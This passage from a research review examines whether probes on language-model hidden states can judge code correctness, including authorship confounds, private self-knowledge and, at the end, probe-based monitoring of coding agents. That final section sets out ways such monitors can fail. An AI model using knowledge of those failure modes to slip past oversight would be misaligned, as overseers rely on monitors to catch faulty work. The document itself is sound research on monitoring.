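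|---|---|---|
| Human edits (R2E-Gym) | 2.6 | 63.5% |
| Edits by rules and models (SWE-smith) | 1.2 | 65.9% |
| Agent told to introduce a bug | 1.3 | 54.6% |
| Agent adding a feature | 4.2 | 41.4% |

The accidental bugs came closest to the human mix of bug types, while SWE-smith had too many logic and condition errors. A language model helped assign the types, so the comparison is approximate. The accidental bugs also came with larger changes, averaging 4,376 tokens compared with 353 for the human edits. The size of these changes may explain why the bugs were harder to fix, and it makes them unsuitable as pairs that differ only in the fault.

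Deliberate bugs can also look realistic. *WitnessGym* (2026) injects bugs into real projects, and in blinded comparisons these were hard to tell apart from historical bugs. A third option is to use real programs that are already similar. The SemDiff dataset, from *SemGuard* (2025), matches wrong submissions with nearly identical correct ones and marks the line where their meaning diverges. Such pairs would keep the difference small without an artificial edit, and a direction fitted on them could show how much of the BigCodeBench failure is due to unrealistic faults.

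## Using a direction learned from supplied code to judge the model's own samples

Labelled supplied code is easy to collect, so it would be convenient to fit a correctness direction on it once and apply that direction to code the model writes. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues tried this in a second experiment, and a search found no study that tests this transfer more directly.

### Ranking ten samples from one model

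Each of the four models from the four-choice test wrote ten programs at temperature 1 for each of 121 HumanEval tasks and 367 BigCodeBench tasks. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues then ranked each model's programs with directions fitted on pairs of supplied code from the same benchmark (15 pairs for HumanEval, 46 for BigCodeBench), from MBPP+ (24) or from the synthetic set (5). They chose the layer using an equal number of other pairs from the same source.

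The scoring step appears to be the same as in the four-choice test, with each finished program placed in a concept prompt. If so, the model was rereading its own code as part of its input. This is a good way to isolate the effect of who wrote the code, because the surrounding prompt stays the same. It does not show how the direction would perform on the hidden states the model computes while writing.

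The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the top-ranked program passed.

| Benchmark and model | Random choice | Likelihood | Direction from the same benchmark | Direction from MBPP+ | Direction from synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval: Mistral | 38.0 | 33.9 | 41.3 | 35.5 | 41.3 |
| HumanEval: Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.5 | 80.2 | 85.1 | 28.1 | 85.1 |
| HumanEval: CodeLlama | 35.5 | 39.7 | 35.5 | 30.6 | 31.4 |
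| HumanEval: OpenCoder | 76.9 | 76.0 | 63.6 | 70.2 | 80.2 |
| BigCodeBench: Mistral | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| BigCodeBench: Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| BigCodeBench: CodeLlama | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| BigCodeBench: OpenCoder | 7.6 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 8.2 | 8.4 |

On HumanEval, the directions fitted on the benchmark's own pairs averaged 56.4%, compared with 53.7% for random choice. That small advantage came entirely from Qwen2.5-Coder. Across the other three models, the directions averaged 46.8%, below the 50.1% for random choice.

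Qwen2.5-Coder's gain may also be easier to achieve than it looks. When it wrote a single program at temperature 0.2, it passed 85.1% of the tasks, so many of its failures at temperature 1 probably come from the more random sampling. Choosing programs by likelihood also avoided most of these failures, as did using RankEF, a separate ranking model trained on the results of running code, which reached 81.0%.

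On BigCodeBench, the directions fitted on the benchmark's own pairs did worse than random choice for all four models, though only by 8 tasks for Mistral and 3 for each of the others. Three larger models had all failed these tasks, so there were few passing programs to find. Out of 1,468 rankings across the four models, the top-ranked program passed 51 times with these directions, 68 times with random choice, 76 times with the MBPP+ directions and 81 times with the synthetic ones.

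The random baseline is uncertain. All eight of its published values correspond to whole numbers of tasks, which suggests that it was computed from one random pick per task instead of the average pass rate. A baseline computed this way has a standard error of up to 4.5 percentage points on HumanEval and roughly 1 point on BigCodeBench. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues report that only a few of their comparisons reached statistical significance.

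They also used only the first of their ten data splits. HumanEval accuracy in the four-choice test had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points across the splits, so another split might have given noticeably different directions.

Even where ranking helped, it did not always beat a simpler approach. On BigCodeBench, writing one program per task at temperature 0.2 solved more tasks than writing ten at temperature 1 and choosing the top-ranked one. This held for both Qwen2.5-Coder (7.4%) and OpenCoder (11.4%), whichever direction was used for ranking.

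### Looking further down the ranking

The results look better if a user checks several programs. With the direction fitted on HumanEval, at least one of Mistral's top five programs passed in 64.5% of tasks, close to the 67.8% in which any of the ten passed. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the figures were 95.0% and 95.9%. On BigCodeBench, with the synthetic direction, at least one of the top five programs passed in 21.0% of tasks for OpenCoder and 10.4% for Mistral.

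A random ranking would produce much of this improvement. If one of ten programs passes, a random order puts it in the top five half the time. If two pass, at least one is in the top five 78% of the time. On BigCodeBench, the strongest kind of direction improved on a single low-temperature attempt by 51.1% on average, while a random order improved on it by 32.5%. The strongest kind was also chosen from three fitting sources after the results were known, but a user would have to choose a source in advance.

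Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues interpret the experiment as evidence of robust transfer. They suggest that one well-fitted direction could rank solutions to new tasks without any examples from those tasks. Directions from outside the benchmark do relatively better here than in the four-choice test, and they propose that a model's correctness signal may be more consistent when the same model wrote every candidate. They also list as a possible weakness that the change in who wrote the candidates may partly explain the difference.

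On BigCodeBench, directions from the benchmark's own pairs averaged 53.0% in the four-choice test, those from MBPP+ 35.8% and those from the synthetic pairs 24.5%. The order reversed on the models' own samples, where the synthetic directions came first and the benchmark's own came last.

### The authorship confound

One possible reason is that the correct code in the benchmark pairs is a reference solution and the incorrect code is model-written, so a direction fitted on the pairs can partly reflect who wrote the code. That helps in the four-choice test, where the right answer is again the reference solution, but not when one model wrote all ten candidates.

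A single model wrote each synthetic pair, so the pairs offer no such cue. This is an inference from how Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues built the pairs. They do not make the argument, and their results test it only indirectly.

A small example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a program's hidden state has two coordinates, one for correctness and one for authorship, each with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. Correct programs average 0.5 higher than incorrect ones on the first coordinate. Reference solutions average 2 higher than model-written programs on the second. The mean difference between the classes in the benchmark pairs is then

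$$v = (0.5,\ 2), \qquad \|v\| = \sqrt{0.5^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.06$$

When two programs differ by $\delta$ on average, the direction ranks them correctly with probability

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{v \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\|v\|}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both programs contribute noise. For a reference solution and a failed attempt, $\delta = (0.5, 2)$. For a passing and a failing sample from the same model, $\delta = (0.5, 0)$, because authorship no longer differs.

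| Direction | Reference solution against failed attempt | Passing against failing own sample |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference from benchmark pairs | 93% | 53% |
| Correctness coordinate alone | 64% | 64% |

The benchmark direction looks far better than the correctness coordinate alone on the kind of pair used to fit it, but it is almost useless on the model's own samples. If five of a model's ten samples pass, a sample picked at random passes 50% of the time. The highest-scoring sample passes about 55% of the time with the benchmark direction and about 70% of the time with the correctness coordinate alone.

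The ranking experiment used PCA instead of the mean difference, but PCA would have the same problem. If the order of subtraction alternates between pairs, the differences in this example vary most along the line between the two class means, so with enough data PCA finds the same axis.

Choosing the layer could make the confound worse. The validation pairs also contain a reference solution and a failed attempt, so the procedure selects whichever layer best separates the two. If one layer gives a clear authorship cue and another a cleaner correctness signal, the procedure would tend to select the first, just as it would select 93% over 64% in the table.

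### How well authorship explains the results

On BigCodeBench, the synthetic directions beat those fitted to the benchmark itself for every model, although the margin for Qwen2.5-Coder is a single task. OpenCoder shows a similar pattern on HumanEval, with 80.2% for the synthetic direction and 63.6% for the HumanEval-fitted one.

The MBPP+ training pairs also contain an authorship difference, but on BigCodeBench the directions fitted to them matched or slightly beat random choice for all four models and selected almost as many passing programs as the synthetic directions. An authorship cue alone can't explain both this result and the poor results of the BigCodeBench-fitted directions.

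HumanEval's pairs also mix authorship with correctness, but the directions learned from them tied with the synthetic ones for Mistral and Qwen2.5-Coder and beat them for CodeLlama. The correctness gap may be larger in HumanEval, because its failed attempts came from much smaller models, whose mistakes may be more obvious than those in BigCodeBench's. If the correctness gap in the example were 1.5 instead of 0.5, the mixed direction would rank 74% of own-sample pairs correctly. A larger gap is a plausible explanation, but it was chosen to fit the result.

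The simple example also can't explain scores below random choice, since its benchmark direction always keeps some correctness signal. To fall below 50%, the model's failing samples would have to resemble reference solutions slightly more than its passing samples do. In the example, a shift of just over 0.125 along the authorship coordinate would be enough:

$$v \cdot (0.5,\ -0.125) = 0.25 - 0.25 = 0$$

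This could happen if a model's less typical programs are both more like someone else's code and more likely to fail. Qwen2.5-Coder's results on HumanEval offer some support, because choosing its most probable program worked much better than random choice, and the MBPP+ direction did much worse. On BigCodeBench, all four benchmark-fitted directions fell short, but choosing the most probable program did no better than random choice on average, so there is little sign of the same process there.

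A badly chosen layer may better explain the most extreme result. Selecting programs with Qwen2.5-Coder's MBPP+ direction gave a passing HumanEval program in only 28.1% of tasks. In the four-choice test, the same kind of direction scored 39.6% with the chosen layer and 65.6% with the best one. Asking Qwen2.5-Coder to state its confidence also reversed the ranking, putting a passing program first in only 24.8% or 26.4% of tasks, depending on the question. That method uses no fitted direction, so an authorship cue in the training pairs can't have caused the reversal there.

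Existing data could separate some of these explanations. The two programs in each seeded-bug pair also don't differ in authorship, and there are thousands of these pairs instead of five, but Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues tested the directions learned from them only on other authors' programs. Testing those directions on each model's own ten samples would show whether the synthetic directions did well because both programs in a pair had the same author or because of something particular to the five synthetic pairs.

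### Directions fitted on the model's own code

Fitting the direction on passing and failing programs written by the same model also removes the confound. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, did this with Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. They applied the PCA method of Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues to one passing and one failing sample per training task. They also trained a logistic regression on hidden states from a prompt that asks the model whether its program is correct.

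These results roughly indicate how well a direction can judge a model's own code when the author doesn't change between fitting and testing. On BigCodeBench, the PCA direction's AUC was 0.590 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.608 for gpt-oss. These figures pool tasks, so they include any benefit from recognising hard tasks. BigCodeBench therefore seems difficult for this method even without a change of author, and the poor rankings on that benchmark may not be due to a bad choice of fitting pairs.

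Campos and colleagues also changed the programming language while keeping the author and the set of tasks fixed. They split the tasks so that no test task had appeared in training in any language. The table shows the average AUC across Python, C++ and Java.

| Model and method | Same language | Different language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder: logistic regression | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-Coder: PCA direction | 0.807 | 0.799 |
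| gpt-oss: logistic regression | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| gpt-oss: PCA direction | 0.760 | 0.666 |

A probe's AUC can drop by as much as 0.17 even when the code's author stays the same. A similar drop when a probe trained on supplied code is tested on the model's own code would therefore be weak evidence for two separate correctness signals, unless the experiment also kept the language, benchmark and kind of task the same.

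When Campos and colleagues compared only programs for the same task, the AUC after a change of language was between 0.58 and 0.64 for every method and both models. This comparison is closer to ranking ten samples. For Qwen3-Coder, the model's stated probability that the program was correct had the highest AUC, 0.629. The 64% for the correctness coordinate in the example above is therefore realistic for a model's own code, but the authorship gap of 2 is still an assumption.

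Where the probe reads the states may also matter. For logistic regression on Qwen3-Coder's own programs, the same-task AUC was 0.553 when the model reread the program in the judging prompt and 0.620 at the last token of the code in its original context. For gpt-oss, the difference was negligible (0.772 and 0.781). If Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues placed the samples in concept prompts, they may have lost some information available while the model wrote. Campos and colleagues trained a separate probe for each position, so their comparison does not show whether one probe would work at both.

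### Evidence from ordinary text

Researchers have compared supplied and self-written text more directly outside programming. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained probes to find hallucinations, meaning claims that the source text does not support, in news summaries, conversations based on a given fact and restaurant descriptions based on a list of attributes.

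One dataset contained responses written by LLaMA-2-13B, and three annotators marked the unsupported words in each. To build the other dataset, the researchers started with reference responses and created mismatches with the source. For the summaries, people edited the response. For the other two tasks, the researchers usually changed the source instead. For instance, a reply calling Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the century became unsupported when they rewrote the source to call him one of the least known.

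Probes trained on the edited examples transferred poorly to LLaMA-2-13B's own hallucinations. Both the supported and the unsupported responses in the edited dataset were based on reference text, so the probes could not have succeeded in training simply by separating human from model writing. Removing the authorship confound may therefore be necessary for good transfer but not sufficient.

The cause could still be the errors themselves, since a model's accidental hallucination may differ from a deliberate mismatch much as a failed attempt differs from a seeded bug. Error rates also differed, which would affect any measure that depends on a threshold. Half of the edited responses contained a hallucination, compared with 28% of the model's own summaries and 70% of its conversational replies.

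*HACK* (2025) mentions that a probe trained on a general dataset was worse at detecting a model's own hallucinations than one trained on data built specifically for that model. Probes transferred well between different prompts designed to make the same model hallucinate, so matching the prompt doesn't fully explain the advantage of model-specific data. But a model-specific dataset can differ from a general one in its questions as well as in who wrote the answers.

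*Grounding Probes* (2026) studies only supplied text. One model reads responses written by others, and a probe on its hidden states is used to detect unsupported claims. The experiments hold out some of the writers during training to test whether the probe works on unfamiliar writers. They include no probe on a writer's own hidden states, so they can't show whether a model would judge its own text better or worse than text by others. The same hold-out method would be useful for code because it tests for dependence on a writer's style without using self-written programs.

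Research on true and false sentences offers limited help in predicting whether a direction learned from supplied code will work on the model's own samples. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues describe an unresolved dispute over whether one truth direction works across datasets. Some researchers report a nearly universal boundary between true and false statements, while others find uneven transfer or argue that truthfulness varies by degree. These studies mainly change the topic, the logical form or the task, so a direction could work across all of them and still fail on the model's own output.

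### The reverse test

The search found no experiment on code that fits a probe on a model's own programs and tests it on supplied ones. Yu and colleagues used directions from supplied code to make a model write more secure programs, which is a different task from ranking programs the model has already written.

Fitting a direction on the model's own samples and testing it on supplied code would be more informative than the existing test, which does the reverse. In the example, a direction fitted this way contains no authorship cue, so it would keep its 64% accuracy on reference solutions and failed attempts. If the correctness signals for own and supplied code were entirely separate, its accuracy would fall to 50%.

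| Fitted on | Tested on | Shared signal with an authorship cue | Two separate signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions and failed attempts | Own samples | 53% | 50% |
| Own samples | Reference solutions and failed attempts | 64% | 50% |
| Another model's passing and failing programs | Own samples | 64% | 50% |

The two predictions in the first row, which corresponds to the experiment by Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, are almost the same. With one pair per task, an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level would take about 1,700 tasks when distinguishing 53% from 50%, and about 100 when distinguishing 64% from 50%. HumanEval might be just large enough for the second or third row if most of its tasks had both passing and failing samples.

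## What the comparison says about self-knowledge

Three claims must hold before a successful probe shows that a model knows when its code is wrong, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The hidden states contain information about correctness | A probe beats guessing on new programs, including several programs for the same task |
| The information is private to the model | A probe on this model's states beats probes on other models' states, after allowing for how well each model reads code |
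| The model uses the information | Changing it in the hidden states changes what the model writes or answers |

Same-task experiments support the claim about information, although the amount is often smaller than a pooled AUC suggests. Campos and colleagues compared a probe at the end of Qwen3-Coder's programs with one at the last prompt token, before the model had written any code. Across all tasks, the AUCs were almost equal, at 0.895 and 0.891. Among programs for the same task, they were 0.620 and 0.514. The second figure is close to chance because the prompt probe's input is the same for every program written for a task. For gpt-oss, the code added more, raising the pooled AUC from 0.720 to 0.864.

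### What transfer leaves open

If a direction fitted on supplied code also ranked a model's own samples well, the model might have learned to check code in general. It could then check any program in its input, including its own, without any special insight into how it wrote that program.

A probe's failure to transfer is also hard to interpret. Different tasks, a different programming language or an authorship confound can lower its accuracy even if the model has a good shared signal of correctness.

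Even a real difference between results on a model's own code and on supplied code would not show privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about the model's correctness that its own hidden states hold and another model's do not. The model might make such distinctive mistakes that only a probe fitted on its code can detect them, yet a probe fitted on the same code using a second model's hidden states might detect them equally well. Transfer experiments change only the code, so a test for privileged self-knowledge also has to change the model that reads it.

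A model's information about itself could help more in predicting correctness before the program is written. Once the code exists, a perfect reader could determine whether it passes from the task, the code and the tests alone. Before then, the result also depends on the weights of the model that will write the code.

### Two readers and two authors

The simplest suitable experiment has two models, A and B, each of which reads code by both. For each combination, researchers fit a probe on the reader's hidden states and test it on new tasks. Both readers get exactly the same programs. The AUCs here are invented:

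| | Code by A | Code by B |
|---|---|---|
| A reads | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| B reads | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Model A does better on its own code than on B's, but A's code may just be easier to judge. It also beats B on A's code, but A may be the better reader. To separate these effects, write the AUC for reader $r$ and author $a$ as

$$\text{AUC}_{r,a} = \mu + s_r + e_a + p_r\,\mathbb{1}[r = a]$$

where $\mu$ is a baseline, $s_r$ is the reader's skill, $e_a$ is how easy the author's code is to judge, and $p_r$ is any advantage in reading one's own code. The measure of interest is the difference between two differences:

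$$D = (\text{AUC}_{A,A} - \text{AUC}_{B,A}) - (\text{AUC}_{A,B} - \text{AUC}_{B,B})$$

Each bracket compares two readers on the same code, so $e_a$ cancels. The first bracket leaves $s_A - s_B + p_A$ and the second leaves $s_A - s_B - p_B$. Subtracting them removes reader skill too, and $D = p_A + p_B$. In the example,

$$D = (0.80 - 0.78) - (0.76 - 0.79) = 0.05$$

or an average advantage of 0.025 for each model. The grid cannot show how the two models share the 0.05 between them.

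Reader skill and code difficulty cancel only if their effects on AUC add, but AUC cannot exceed 1, so differences shrink near that limit. Suppose instead that the effects add on a normal scale, with $\text{AUC} = \Phi(z)$, and that neither model has an advantage on its own code. Let A be the better reader by 1 unit of $z$ and B's code be easier to judge by 0.5. If B reading A's code has $z = 0.5$, A's AUCs are 0.93 on its own code and 0.98 on B's, and B's are 0.69 on A's code and 0.84 on its own. $D$ is then 0.11, even though neither model has an advantage on its own code. The four values in the first example are too close together for this to matter much, but readers of very different ability could produce a false result.

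Detecting a small effect also takes a lot of data. With one pair of programs per task and independent errors in each cell, an 80% chance of detecting a $D$ of 0.05 at the usual 5% level requires about 2,100 tasks for each author, while HumanEval has 164. The number may be lower because both readers judge the same programs, so some of their errors will cancel.

### Grids for exam questions

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, filled in several grids of this kind with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They fine-tuned each reader to predict whether a given model's answer was right, instead of fitting a probe. In one version the reader saw only the question, and in the other it also saw the response. Applying the measure to their published AUCs gives these values of $D$:

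| Pair of models | Question only | Question and response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | +0.025 | −0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | +0.018 | −0.028 |

With about 3,500 test questions, differences this small could be noise. The choice of reader mattered far more. In another test, without fine-tuning, five models judged their own answers and one another's. The average AUC ranged from 0.55 with Mistral-7B as the reader to 0.82 with Qwen3-8B. Models averaged 0.685 on their own answers and 0.694 on the others'. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a stronger reader helps more than self-knowledge does.

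The negative values with responses visible plausibly arise because a model that has learned a false fact will use it in an answer and then miss the mistake when judging that answer, whereas another model may have learned the fact correctly. The same could happen with code if a model has learned the wrong default value for a library function. $D$ would then combine the effects of private information and shared blind spots, and it could be zero even if both were present.

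Their experiment closest to programming used Spider, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. A predictor trained on the records of several models reached AUCs of 0.891 for Qwen2.5-7B's queries and 0.929 for Llama3.1-8B's, while predictors trained only on the records of the model that wrote the queries reached 0.838 and 0.901. Correct queries from different models therefore seem to share many of the same signs. These predictors were all versions of Qwen3-8B, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model is best at judging its own queries.

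Gros and Devanbu found that small models' hidden states carry at least some information about whether GPT-4o's programs are correct. Their data can't show whether GPT-4o's own hidden states carry more, because those states are not public.

### Familiarity with one's own style

A positive $D$ could come from familiarity alone. A model's own code uses names, idioms and layouts to which the model assigns high probability, and the model's hidden states may represent the logic of such code more clearly. Similarly, a programmer may find bugs faster in code laid out the way she likes, without inside information about whether it works. $D$ cannot separate this effect from that of private information because both occur in the same two cells.

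Familiarity may also be a matter of degree. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that, in tests of models' judgments about language, similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage a model has in judging itself. On this view, a model predicts itself well because no other model is as similar to it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, but does not treat it as evidence that the model monitors its own processing. A model closely related to A, such as another fine-tuned version of the same base model, would therefore be a useful third reader.

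Rewriting the programs without changing what they do would test for familiarity more directly. The faulty loop for HumanEval/121 could become `sum(v for v in lst[1::2] if v % 2)`, which still adds the odd values at odd positions. Researchers would rerun the tests and keep only rewrites with unchanged results. They could put all the programs into one neutral style, or swap the styles of A's and B's programs. The table gives the expected sign of $D$, with each rewritten program still attributed to its original author.

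| Source of the advantage | Original programs | Neutral style | Swapped styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | Positive | About zero | Negative |
| The kinds of mistake each author makes | Positive | Positive | Positive |

Real results would be less clear, because renaming variables leaves the choice of algorithm intact, and that choice can be as much a habit as the names are. A rewrite could also erase useful evidence, such as an improbable token where the model was unsure. Swapping styles is the better test because it should reverse the result if familiarity is the cause, and a general loss of information would not.

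### When other models agree

The most thorough test of private information in hidden states, *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), uses questions with short answers. It covers three models of similar size (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B) and five datasets. Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA test factual knowledge, and MATH and GSM1K test mathematical reasoning.

Each model first answered the questions at temperature 0. Ashuach and colleagues then trained logistic regression probes to predict whether a given model's answer was correct, using the hidden state at the last token of the question. They trained separate probes on the model's own states, the other two models' states and those of a text-embedding model. They averaged the AUC over every fifth layer and compared the model's own probe with the best outside probe.

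On the full test sets, models generally had no advantage in predicting their own correctness, except for Gemma, which gained about 0.02 on the factual datasets. But Gemma's states were also usually the best outside predictor of whether the other models' answers were correct, so Ashuach and colleagues attribute its gain to generally better representations.

The researchers suspected that private information was hard to detect because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. If Llama's states revealed only whether Llama would succeed, they would still predict Qwen's result on a factual question about 80% of the time. An outside probe reading Llama's states could therefore predict Qwen's results well by using Llama's private information about itself.

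To remove this shortcut, they kept the probes trained on all questions but tested them only where the two models disagreed. Each model's own probe now beat the outside probes in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage was about 5%, measured as the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUC:

$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{outside}}}{1 - \text{AUC}_{\text{outside}}}$$

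The differences in AUC itself were small. In a later version that added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to the comparison, they ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 when averaged across layers, and seven of the nine were statistically significant. At the best layer, they ranged from 0.030 to 0.081. The published figures imply that the models' own probes had AUCs of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions.

There was no such advantage in mathematics, even on questions where models disagreed. On MATH, the difference stayed near zero at every depth. On GSM1K, the outside probes usually did better, though each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions. For facts, the advantage was absent in the early layers, appeared roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, and then grew. This fits a model retrieving a fact from its memory as it processes the question.

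Choosing questions where two models disagree makes the outside probes look worse. On these questions, the other model succeeds exactly when the target fails, so any sign of its own success in its hidden states misleads a probe trying to predict the target's success. The gap may therefore overstate a model's advantage over a neutral observer. Still, this would not happen if hidden states held no private information, because the other model's states would then have no special link to its own success.

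Much of the signal was not private. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, a probe on the model's own states kept 54 to 75% of its advantage over chance. The probe was probably distinguishing familiar topics from unfamiliar ones.

They did not test code, which they describe as a hybrid domain, and they applied their probes to the questions before the models had answered. The closest experiment in programming is Di Cicco's probe on the prompt, but it used a single model, so it could not test whether the information was private to that model.

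Code probably resembles both of their cases, factual recall and mathematics, depending on the task. A model that uses an obscure library function has to recall its name and arguments, much as it would recall a fact. BigCodeBench has many such tasks, so a small private signal before the model writes its code would be unsurprising. A contest problem from LiveCodeBench depends more on working out an algorithm, which is closer to mathematics. Finished code also shows the recalled function and arguments, so any reader that knows the library can check them. The mathematical result is therefore probably the better guide for judging finished programs.

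### Predicting one's own behaviour

Another way to test for private information is to train models to predict their own behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected thousands of unexpected responses and edited the prompts to find their causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 explanations of a function `randomNum(max, min)`. Renaming the parameters to `a` and `b` reduced this to 1 in 30.

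They then showed a model its own conversation and asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. To test for privileged access, they trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 examples about Qwen, and did the same with examples about Llama. A model with useful private information about itself should have outperformed the other model trained on the same data, but in both cases the other model did just as well.

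*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) had earlier found the opposite. Models trained to explain their own internal processes did so better than other models trained on the same task, even more capable ones. This held for three kinds of explanation, including the effects of replacing internal states and of removing parts of the input. One of the tests resembled a narrow version of Karvonen and colleagues' task and used the same pair of models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that with more varied behaviour a model needs more training before private information starts to help.

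Other recent tests mostly favour outside observers. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that Llama and Qwen were not consistently better at explaining their own behaviour than each other's, and that general ability mattered at least as much as whether a model was explaining itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behaviour from records of their past results, and their predictions correlated at 0.19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records correlated at 0.28. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that models predict their own sampling temperature no better than that of other models.

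These studies measure models' self-reports, so a negative result does not rule out private information in the hidden states that a model may be unable to express in its output. Positive results also need careful interpretation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that, in the tasks it examines, a linear probe on the input embeddings matched the model's own performance. Input embeddings are the vectors that enter the first layer, before any processing, so success on those tasks did not require access to the model's internal computation.

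### Information a model does not use

A probe is a separate classifier, so finding information with it does not show that the model's later layers can use that information. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference on short Python programs that return a single digit, which the model had to work out without running the program.

The first test at each layer was whether a linear probe could recover the right digit from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The second test moved the same state into a new prompt that contained the question but not the program, and let the model's remaining layers finish the computation. If the model produced the right digit, those layers could use the state without access to the code.

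In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the state became usable an average of 10.7 layers after the probe first recovered the answer, or about 38% of the model's depth. Across 16 models, the average gap was between 24 and 42% of depth. Chance could account for part of the gap, because the probe is tested at every layer and may be correct by luck at an early one. However, the main findings held when Chen and colleagues required a correct result in two or three consecutive layers.

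In some failures, the probe found the right digit but the state never became usable. Copying the early state into one of the last few layers produced the correct answer in 22 to 38% of these cases, depending on the type of program. In other failures, the state became usable but later layers changed it. Restoring the usable state in a later layer corrected 47.8% of those answers on average. These results show that a model can compute something useful and still give the wrong answer. They don't describe a practical repair method, because Chen and colleagues needed the right answer to choose which state to restore.

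The experiment concerns a program's output rather than its correctness, but a model could also fail to use a correctness signal. This might explain why steering DiffuCoder towards passing programs did not improve its code.

Conversely, part of a hidden state can control a model's answer but contain little information about whether that answer is right. Campos and colleagues asked models to judge their own programs with "Yes" or "No", and used a trained method to find six directions in the hidden states that control the verdict. When they copied the components along these directions from one program's hidden state to another's, the verdict followed 91 to 95% of the time in gpt-oss's later layers. Yet when the programming language changed, a probe on those six directions predicted whether the verdict was right with an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than a probe on random directions. In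 Qwen3-Coder, directions that controlled the verdict equally well remained informative about whether it was right.

Campos and colleagues also trained probes on the whole hidden state to predict whether a model's verdict was right. For gpt-oss on LiveCodeBench, the probe's AUC was 0.829, compared with 0.569 for the model's confidence in its verdict. Most of this gap may reflect a bias toward rejecting correct programs rather than unused knowledge. On one data split, gpt-oss accepted 44.6% of its programs although 80.4% passed. The published rates imply that about 90% of its acceptances were right, but only about 27% of its rejections. A rule that predicted every "Yes" was right and every "No" was wrong would therefore reach an AUC of about 0.81 from the verdict alone. Qwen3-Coder's verdicts had no such imbalance, and its probe did only slightly better than its confidence, with an AUC of 0.699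 compared with 0.672.

### Weighing the two cases

The argument for self-knowledge is that a model may have private information that ordinary tests can miss. Most models succeed on the same easy questions and fail on the same hard ones, so averaging over all questions makes other models look well informed about the one being tested. When Ashuach and colleagues removed those questions, every model had an advantage over the others on every factual dataset, and the advantage grew with layer depth, as expected if it came from memory. Models trained to explain their own computations have also outperformed more capable outside models. A grid on finished code could miss private information because a model reading its own code may have the same blind spots it had when writing it. Later layers may also fail to use information in the hidden states, so a model's poor account of itself is weak evidence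 that those states contain nothing private.

A sceptic can accept all the probe results on code and still reject the claim that a model has private self-knowledge. A model has the same hidden states for a program it wrote and an exact pasted copy, so the act of writing adds nothing for a probe to find. General skill at reading code and a sense of which tasks are hard could produce every AUC reported for a model's own programs. Outsiders given the same evidence usually match the model, and stronger ones often beat it. Even on factual questions, the model's advantage is a few hundredths of AUC where the probes perform close to chance, and it concerns answers the model has not yet written.

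The sceptical case is stronger for finished programs. It explains the existing results without assuming that a model has private information about its own code, and no complete grid on code contradicts it. The question is more open before a model starts writing, especially when success depends on recalling a rarely used library. Di Cicco's experiment could test this if a second model read the same prompts and a probe were trained on its states to predict the first model's results. Tasks that only one of the two models can solve would be the most informative, if there were enough of them.

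## Monitoring coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project over many steps, reading files, editing them and running commands. Its context can hold repository code that people wrote, its own edits, edits by other agents, and tool output such as error messages and test results. A probe that monitors the agent will run on all of these kinds of text, even if it was fitted on only one.

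An agent's own code can also appear as tool output, as when the agent prints a file it has just edited. Suppose an agent writes the faulty loop for HumanEval/121 and runs a test, and the output shows 3 instead of the expected 12. Every later hidden state can reflect that output, so a probe that flags the loop after the test may be detecting the test result, which a simple text search would also find.

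There are three main ways to monitor an agent's code with a probe:

| Arrangement | Access it needs | What has to transfer | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the agent's states as it writes | The agent's own weights, while it runs | From labelled code to long sessions of mixed code | The probe detects the task, the stage of the work or a test result |
| Have the same model reread the patch in a fresh context | The same weights, but only after the edit | From supplied code to the model's own code | The model has the same blind spots as when it wrote the patch |
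| Have a second, open-weight model read the patch | The text of the patch and the second model's weights | From the training programs to this agent's code | The second model reads code poorly, or the agent's style and bugs are unfamiliar |

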